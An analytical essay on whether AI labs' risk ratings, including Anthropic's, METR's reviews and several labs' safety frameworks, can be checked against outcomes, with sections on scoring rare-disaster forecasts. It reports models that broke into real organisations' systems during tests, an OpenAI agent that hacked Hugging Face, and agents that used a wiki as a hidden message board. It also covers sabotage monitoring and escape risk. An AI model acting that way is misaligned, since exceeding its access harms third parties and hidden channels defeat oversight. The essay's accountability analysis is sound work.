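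Even friendly follow-ups can bias a survey if they go only to people who gave a particular answer. Suppose three of 16 people think a replacement is likely, but one of them misreads the question and ticks "unlikely". Two of the other 13 also misread it and tick "likely", so the employer has four "likely" answers. It talks to those four people and honestly corrects the two mistakes, but never contacts the person who wrongly ticked "unlikely". It therefore reports that two people think a replacement is likely, when three do.

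METR also objected that proving a model can't do a researcher's whole job doesn't prove that the danger is remote, because AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers. For instance, it could run and analyse every experiment while people decided what to study.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field, and because its own tests had found the model less capable than that.

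Anthropic therefore seems to have been right, but its published evidence was too weak to show it. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic ruled. One correct answer is also weak evidence of skill, since a person who said "not yet" about every model would have been right too.

#### What happened after three months?

The survey's three-month period ended in about May. METR's remark about the lack of credible reports is close to a check on the forecast, but METR finished its review slightly early, on 27 April, and nobody designed the remark as a check. Anthropic had set no date or method for checking the forecast in its report's section on automated research.

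The forecast would also have been difficult to check. Staff were judging what the model could become if people worked on it, but by April Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so hardly anyone had a reason to try. To make the forecast scorable, Anthropic would have had to decide in advance which researcher's work the model would have to do, who would build the replacement, and how much they could spend.

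Staff opinion had shifted by the summer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were starting to say that AI could replace junior employees within several months. They were judging newer models, so their answers don't contradict the February survey, but they show how quickly such a ruling can go out of date.

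Anthropic has also introduced a more promising test, CoBench. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Its strongest internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Stating the 85% figure in advance makes it harder, but not impossible, to explain away a model that reaches it. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the 0.6 mark in February, and Anthropic based its ruling on other evidence.

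### Can staff tell how much AI helps them?

METR is sceptical of the survey partly because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Even after finishing the work, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

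The trial is a poor guide to how useful AI is now. It used tools from early 2025, and the programmers knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most people. In February, METR (2026) reported that programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from no effect, but METR believed the real benefit was larger because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

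The programmers in the first trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they exaggerated what Claude Opus 4.6 could become, and the true risk was lower than their answers implied. But the survey's wording may have pushed them the other way. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust the answers, but it doesn't show that they were too optimistic about safety. The evidence is also indirect, because judging how quickly you finished a task is different from forecasting what a model could do in three months.

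Anthropic's measurements vary widely too. In the February survey, staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. In a later paper, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. By August, The Next Web reported, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

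### Had AI research doubled its pace?

That last judgement matters because Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the version in force since July. For a model to cross the threshold, AI progress must be running, or Anthropic must expect it to run, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

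In August Anthropic ruled that its models had not crossed this threshold by mid-July. METR, in a wider study for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data, thought it plausible that they had. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

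This could become the clearest mistake in a lab's published rulings, but the evidence isn't strong enough yet. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which includes many values below the threshold. The study also covers October, and progress may have sped up after July.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

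Changing a threshold also interrupts the track record. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons, and now asks whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help the relevant people but has ruled that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have ruled that its models crossed the old threshold.

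Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way, and to take precautions with a dangerous model even if it technically falls short of a threshold. He would prefer them to stick to their thresholds even when doing so seems silly. A lab that rewrites a threshold could keep publishing rulings under the old wording for a year or two, so that people can still check earlier predictions against them.

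### The ratings that went up

Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models in almost the same words for most of a year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating. Anthropic then rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, so "very low" evidently covered more than one level of risk.

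Anthropic was also inconsistent within the February report. It rated three of its four risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" to two of them, and the fourth "low". Below the table of ratings, it summed up all four as "low". In the section on automated research, it wrote that the evidence was sufficient to consider the risk "low", then called the same risk "very low" two pages later. The misalignment rating's rise from "very low" to "low" in August was no bigger than that discrepancy.

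Senior people at Anthropic argued over that change. The Next Web describes a review that the company generated with one of its own models, which had access to internal documents and messages. According to the review, the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". If each person had written down a probability, readers could have seen how far apart they were. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call the risk "medium", though he noted that none of these words had a strict definition. So informed people chose three different ratings, and nothing that has happened since could show which was right.

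#### The filters that were off

The correction to the biological and chemical rating had a clearer cause. In February, Anthropic had listed its filters among its main protections, but they were not running on the platforms where contractors evaluated its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models before Anthropic fixed the problem.

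Anthropic then used another model to search the messages for signs of harm, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen conversations from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An assessor who had predicted no harm from contractors would therefore have been right, as far as anyone knows. The February rating was still badly founded, because Anthropic had not considered the danger from contractor platforms at all.

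Someone could have caught this mistake by simply checking whether the filters were running on all the traffic they were meant to cover, though outcomes alone would not have revealed it. Many of a lab's ratings depend on factual assumptions like this, which somebody could check long before any disaster. Anthropic concluded that finding one such gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

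#### METR's review of the new rating

In October METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment. The review questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That agreement is some evidence of low risk, since the reviewers were free to find the arguments unconvincing. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work this way can find a flaw in an argument, but they are unlikely to discover that a safeguard is switched off if the company doesn't know it either.

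### The search that missed an incident

The incidents behind the higher misalignment rating happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had given them access, and in a few cases they broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It did not guarantee that there were only three. The office of US Representative Casar pressed the company on whether it could now confirm that number, and complained that it had not fully answered.

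*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the test records that contained it, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. In February, Anthropic had rated the model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". That rating was about catastrophes, so the incident doesn't refute it, but Anthropic already had relevant evidence in its files when it published the rating.

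Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and an Anthropic model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside company, so unfamiliar kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

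Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The assessors deserve credit for noticing both tendencies, which the company had described in documents published with earlier models. But the company had not noticed that its tests gave the models a chance to act on them against real targets.

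Anthropic's case for a low rating depends partly on its monitoring, which is supposed to reveal models that misbehave. Mowshowitz objects that the company didn't notice these incidents until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring at the time, but it is less clear how far it applies to the monitoring of Anthropic's everyday work, which the company runs separately.

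### What a revised rating and a quiet year can show

A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, so revising a rating doesn't score it, and wouldn't even if the ratings were numbers. If a credit analyst raises the estimated chance that a borrower will default from 2% to 4%, neither estimate can be scored until the borrower repays the loan or defaults.

A long series of revisions can still reveal bias. If assessors use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down. An assessor who raises old risk ratings in nine revisions out of ten was probably too optimistic. Anthropic has revised an old rating only once. The higher misalignment rating applies to newer, more capable models, so it doesn't count as a second revision.

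A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a low risk rating was right. Suppose a lab rates the risk of catastrophe "very low", and you think this is equally likely to mean a yearly risk of 0.1% or 5%. After one year without a catastrophe, the chance that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to about 49%. After five years, it is still about 44%. In practice, you may not learn even this much, because labs replace their models every few months and last year's record is little evidence about this year's model.

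Some harm might also take years to appear. Anthropic defines sabotage as tampering that raises the risk of a future catastrophe, for example by distorting the results of safety research. A model could do this in a year when nothing seemed to go wrong.

An alarming incident doesn't by itself prove that a risk rating was too low. Someone who put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% might still have expected several incidents as serious as a model breaking into a company's website during a test. Such incidents are evidence against the rating only if they are more frequent or more severe than the assessor expected, and the labs seldom publish those expectations.

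### Why the most open lab seems to make the most mistakes

Most of the errors described here are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic publishes so much. It disclosed that five people had first given a different answer in its survey, that its filters had been off, and that its first search had missed an incident. Its August report alone runs to 186 pages. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

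Suppose one lab makes 10 mistakes and publishes 8, while another makes 20 and publishes 2. A reader who counts the published mistakes will think the first lab is four times as bad, although it made half as many mistakes. If journalists and politicians count this way, they give every lab a reason to publish fewer of its mistakes.

OpenAI has had serious failures too. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI officials were surprised in July 2026 when an agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then slowed its development of new models. This was clearly a failure of foresight, but it can count as a wrong forecast in a track record only if OpenAI had written down beforehand how likely it thought such an event was.

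In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. During those months, anyone comparing the labs by their publicly known incidents would have rated OpenAI too favourably.

Openness is only part of the explanation, since a lab can be both frank and careless. Anthropic is also selective about what it discloses. It removed an entire incident from the August report, though its own model-written review ranked that incident among the most informative about misalignment. The review suggested that the company could have published an abstract version.

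A fairer comparison would ask every lab the same questions and count how many of each lab's answers proved wrong. METR took a step towards this with a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the labs might escape their developers' control. The assessment covered a single month, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If the four labs' own assessors had first written down what they expected METR to find, readers could have compared the assessors' accuracy.

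## Are AI labs' risk teams judged on their track record?

AI labs probably don't judge their risk teams on their track record in any systematic way. Nobody can build a useful track record from forecasts like those in Anthropic's February staff survey, because those forecasts had no precise probabilities and no date for checking them.

It is harder to find out whether accurate assessors earn more or keep their jobs longer. Labs publish their safety procedures, but employers seldom publish how they decide on bonuses and dismissals. A lab whose safety framework doesn't mention pay may still reward accuracy privately.

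### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework didn't mention and 100% on one its framework covered in an exemplary way. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

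| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| A company with the best score on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

None of the 12 companies published scores for the likelihood or severity of its risks, so outsiders can't calculate a Brier score from any of the frameworks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk they would accept. If a lab has never decided whether it would tolerate a 1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, its risk team can describe almost any estimate as acceptable.

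The researchers graded documents rather than behaviour, so a lab could score badly despite keeping excellent probability estimates in private, or score well for promising a thorough process that it ran poorly. The rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. The study placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had graded.

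### The three steps, lab by lab

Anthropic has the fullest public record of the five labs in the table, including a corrected rating and a pass mark it set in advance for its CoBench test. But it gives its main risk ratings in words.

OpenAI sometimes returns to an earlier judgement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restated its assessment that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and concluded after further tests that it had. That is a good habit, but a forecast that something "might" happen can't be scored as right or wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That claim is much easier to check, because the company could run regular drills and count how often it met that time.

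Google DeepMind publishes rulings on whether its models have crossed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues marked its framework down for wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", because outsiders can't predict from it what the company will do. Google has experience of scoring forecasters from running prediction markets for its staff, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't provide for anything similar.

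Meta describes the dangers of its models more concretely than most labs do. In one of its scenarios, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. An assessor could easily state the probability that the next model will do this in a test, but Meta's framework doesn't include one.

xAI shows how a lab can lose a prediction altogether. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, the cyber abilities of its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. The change may have had nothing to do with Grok 4, but anyone who wanted to hold xAI to its draft could no longer do so.

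Each lab has recorded, or could easily have recorded, some judgements that others can check. None of the five frameworks includes a promise to compare assessors' accuracy, or to take accuracy into account in pay, promotion or dismissal. The first omission is slightly stronger evidence of what labs actually do than the second, because a lab that compared its assessors would have a reason to advertise it. Readers would trust a "very low" rating more if they knew that its author had usually been right.

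### Who decides whether an assessment is good enough?

METR lists accountability among the common elements of labs' safety policies. Accountability here means oversight that encourages a company to carry out its policy properly, which is different from checking whether its risk assessments were right.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can veto safety decisions. But a critic quoted in the article doubted that this was much of a constraint, since nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

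Anthropic is the only one of the 12 companies whose framework described a senior risk officer in detail. That officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, can also ask for an outside review of a risk report.

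According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he regards it as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Trustees without technical expertise could still find out how last year's forecasts turned out if they had a list of the forecasts and somebody to look up the results.

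At both companies, the people who judge the risk assessment also run the business that wants to release the model. Prendergast's yes-men do well in this setting because an assessor can easily guess which answer would be convenient. The labs' assessors don't necessarily give that answer. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development after its own tests, and Anthropic raised two risk ratings in August.

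Sharma recommends that when someone overrides a safety pause, the company record who did it and why before the release, so that executives can't act first and explain later. The board could also use these records to check how often the advisers' objections were right. Suppose the advisers had objected to 12 releases over three years, the leaders had overruled them each time, and the feared problem had appeared in seven cases. The board would have good reason to take the next objection more seriously. If the problem had appeared in none, the advisers might be too cautious.

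Sharma also calls for clear penalties for executives who bypass a safeguard. That would deter rule-breaking, but an executive who followed every rule and misjudged the risk would face no penalty.

### Could internal auditors check?

Large companies usually have an internal audit team, which examines how well the company controls its risks. The team reports to the board rather than to the managers it is checking. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 0% on internal audit.

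*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking labs' governance as a whole. Outside groups test particular models and safeguards, and since November some have begun to assess OpenAI's safeguards from inside the company. But an auditor could also check whether warnings reach the board, or whether a release gets the approvals the policy requires.

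The paper sets out four choices:

- **What to audit.** Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), or the way the company makes decisions.
- **Whom to employ.** The team could consist of staff, outsiders or a mixture. The authors see advantages in a mixture led by a chief auditor on the staff, who could give outside specialists different levels of access to secrets.
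- **How often to do it.** Labs release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two or three of them.
- **What auditors may see.** Access to code and test results makes for better audits, but increases the risk of leaks.

Auditing models requires scarce experts, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly, whereas auditing decisions is cheaper and stays relevant for longer. Checking a risk team's track record would mostly mean auditing decisions. An auditor doesn't need to understand how a model works to find a forecast from six months ago, see whether it had a probability and a date, and ask what happened. The auditor would need expert help only where the outcome was in dispute.

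The proposal remains largely untested at AI labs, and the paper acknowledges that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors found serious problems with its models but lacked the standing to get them fixed. An audit of forecasts would help only if the board wanted to hear the result.

### What the law requires

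The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing and following a Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta declined.

The Code comes close to requiring a track record. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They send the framework containing these estimates to the EU's AI Office, which should be able to compare them with later events, even if the public can't.

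But the Code doesn't explicitly require anybody to make that comparison. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, asking whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. A conscientious reviewer might decide that a forecasting method wasn't adequate if its last three dates were wrong, but a reviewer could also check only that the company had produced an estimate.

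The Code also requires signatories to give someone responsibility for checking how they manage risk, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including that staff who assess risks have incentives and enough independence to encourage unbiased assessments. This is the closest that either the Code or California's law comes to linking rewards to accuracy, but a lab could satisfy it by shielding assessors' pay from sales targets without ever checking their forecasts.

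California's law SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. State officials could compare these summaries with the serious incidents that developers must also report, but the law doesn't require them to, and the summaries aren't public.

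Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Mowshowitz relays campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework contains no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

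SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. So a lab usually can't be fined for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. That seems sensible, since labs would stop making forecasts if they could be fined for every mistaken one.

The law is more useful for protecting assessors than for judging them. Its whistleblower rules apply specifically to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A lab can't punish them for warning the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for concerns. These rules should make it harder to dismiss an assessor for an unwelcome answer, but they don't address assessors whose answers are welcome but repeatedly wrong.

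*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. The report recommends that California strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate AI models, which suggests that the capacity to check companies' claims is still underdeveloped.

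In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the two sets of rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause over 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. That definition is clear enough to use in a forecast. But the framework also says that OpenAI's older safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently, so an assessor would have to state which definition a forecast used.

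### Who has left, and why?

If labs dismissed risk assessors for inaccuracy, we might see some sign of it in who leaves. But the best-known departures from safety teams since 2024 seem to have had other causes.

Most of these departures were from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who jointly led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, left that October, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI disbanded his team too. At Anthropic, the head of a research team on safeguards resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

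Daniel Kokotajlo had published detailed forecasts about AI before he joined OpenAI, so his record was unusually easy to check. By his own account, he left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, not because of his forecasts.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he disputed its account. The dispute was about confidentiality, not whether he had judged a risk correctly.

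These cases don't rule out quiet dismissals for poor judgement. Journalists are more likely to report that a prominent person has resigned in protest than that a junior analyst's contract has ended. People who leave may also be unable to speak freely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after the press had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit criticism of the company.

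Resignations in protest could change a lab's forecasts even if nobody is judged on accuracy. Suppose ten assessors estimate the yearly risk of a serious accident. Eight say 7.5% and two say 20%, so the average is 10%. If the two most worried assessors resign because they think the company is reckless, the average falls to 7.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. Among stockbrokers, the analysts who left were somewhat more likely to be inaccurate. At AI labs, the people who leave may just be more worried than their colleagues, and without a track record nobody can tell whether losing them makes the lab's forecasts better or worse.

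### The labs' side

Labs can fairly reply that they are being compared with industries that have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But their results suggest that inexperience is a better excuse for weak risk analysis than for weak governance. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 39% for analysing risk, and 75% for governance. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well, while companies in other industries have long known how to appoint an auditor or keep a record of decisions.

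Having a small team is a better excuse for not comparing assessors. Suppose one assessor gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run, another gets 65%, and each answers 20. Despite this big difference in skill, the weaker assessor will do at least as well as the stronger one nearly one time in five. A manager who promoted the winner would often be rewarding luck. The manager could still score the whole team's forecasts together to learn whether they were usually too optimistic.

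Methods also change quickly, so an assessor's record with last year's tests may be a poor guide to performance with this year's. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting a safety rulebook it admitted was out of date. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any large training run continues. Ideally these would be full "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration. Changing methods matter less for forecasts about events, such as whether a model will escape its test environment before June, because those can be scored whatever method the assessor used.

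The labs' best argument may be that they correct themselves in public. Anthropic revised its biological risk rating and also withdrew a claim it had made in a letter to Congress. The letter said that its models' break-ins at real organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as a sign of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the letter better, while suggesting that the right number of mistakes isn't zero.

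Amodei has a point, since a company that never made a mistake would probably be moving too slowly or saying too little. But somebody has to count the right judgements as well as the wrong ones to know whether the error rate is reasonable, because making only three mistakes would be impressive in 300 forecasts but not in five.

Anthropic has started a yearly report on how well it is serving its mission, with comments from the Trust. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its public benefit (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The annual report would be a natural place to list the previous year's forecasts and their results, but Anthropic could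 also choose which forecasts to include.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, thinks Anthropic is good at making rules and explaining its decisions, but weaker at monitoring and reporting its failures. He cites corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, in which insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic's corrections count in its favour because they revealed embarrassing facts that it could have kept quiet. They also put some pressure on the company, which has to explain itself to customers, politicians and soon shareholders. But the assessor who wrote the mistaken rating may feel none of that pressure, and a mistake that nobody at the lab notices won't be corrected.

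## How can forecasts of rare disasters be scored?

An AI lab would have the most trouble scoring its risk assessors' most important forecasts, which are about catastrophes. A credit analyst can see hundreds of loans succeed or fail within a few years, but a lab's assessor may rate the risk of catastrophe only once a year, and with luck no catastrophe will ever happen.

### How long would a lab have to wait?

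Surgeons face a milder version of this problem. In the 1990s, some who had taken up keyhole surgery reported no deaths among their patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pointed out that such a record is consistent with a risk of death as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of operations.

This "rule of three" comes from multiplication. If each operation carries a 3% risk of death, the chance of 100 operations without a death is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or just under 5%. A surgeon with that record can therefore rule out a risk of 3% with the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out 1% takes about 300 operations without a death, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

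A lab that rates the risk of catastrophe once a year gets one trial a year, so it would need 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1%. Rating the risk every quarter would not shorten the wait, because a yearly risk of 1% is only about 0.25% a quarter, which takes 1,200 quarters to rule out. Combining the records of five labs would cut the wait to 60 years, but only if their risks were similar and independent. Labs build similar models in similar ways, so one overlooked danger could affect them all.

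Earlier experience can shorten the wait for enough data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old version causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new version has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new version's risk could be as high as 1.8%. But someone who expects it to resemble the old one, and thinks it very unlikely to be five times as dangerous, would put the upper limit at only 0.11%.

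AI catastrophes have no earlier version to compare against, so two assessors who start with very different opinions of the risk will still disagree after many years without a catastrophe.

### Which score suits tiny probabilities?

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. The logarithmic score separates them better, because it penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

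| Forecast | Brier score, no disaster | Brier score, disaster | Log penalty, no disaster | Log penalty, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.3 |

Suppose the true yearly risk of a disaster is 1%, and one assessor forecasts 0.1% while another forecasts 1%. The first assessor's expected score is less than 1% worse than the second's under the Brier rule, but 25% worse under the logarithmic rule.

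The Brier score can favour a reckless forecast over a sensible one. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who calls it impossible will score better on average than one who says 25%, which Jewson considers plainly the wrong way round. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a probability below 50%, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. They suggest that the logarithmic score may be the better choice when overconfidence could lead to deaths, as with earthquake alarms. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the logarithmic score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

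A drawback of the logarithmic score is that one surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, warn that the score may be undesirable if people have trouble judging small probabilities, as most people do. A lab could cap the penalty at 6.9 by refusing forecasts below 0.1%, but it would then not learn whether an assessor can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

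A better formula can't make up for missing data either. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, over 10,000 trials. The results clearly favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occurred, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the chance of more than 12 events is only about one in five. In every year without a disaster, both scores put an assessor who said 0.1% slightly ahead of one who said 1%, even if 1% is correct.

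### Scoring the steps towards a disaster

Nuclear engineers faced this difficulty in the 1970s, when there had been too few reactor accidents to estimate how often they happen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 split a catastrophic failure into smaller, observable events, such as a part breaking, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole failure.

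Suppose a lab's risk assessor thinks that an AI model could cause a catastrophe through sabotage only if three things happen in the same year: the model attempts serious sabotage (20%), monitoring misses the attempt (10%), and staff then fail to contain the damage (5%). Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.1%. Nobody can test the 0.1% directly, but the lab could test the 10% by staging 300 acts of sabotage a year and counting how many its monitoring misses.

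The weak point is multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent. A model capable of evading the monitoring would probably also be harder to contain. If containment fails in 50% of those cases instead of 5%, the yearly risk is 1%, ten times the original estimate, even if the monitoring performs exactly as the assessor predicted. Staged sabotage may also be easier to detect than real sabotage.

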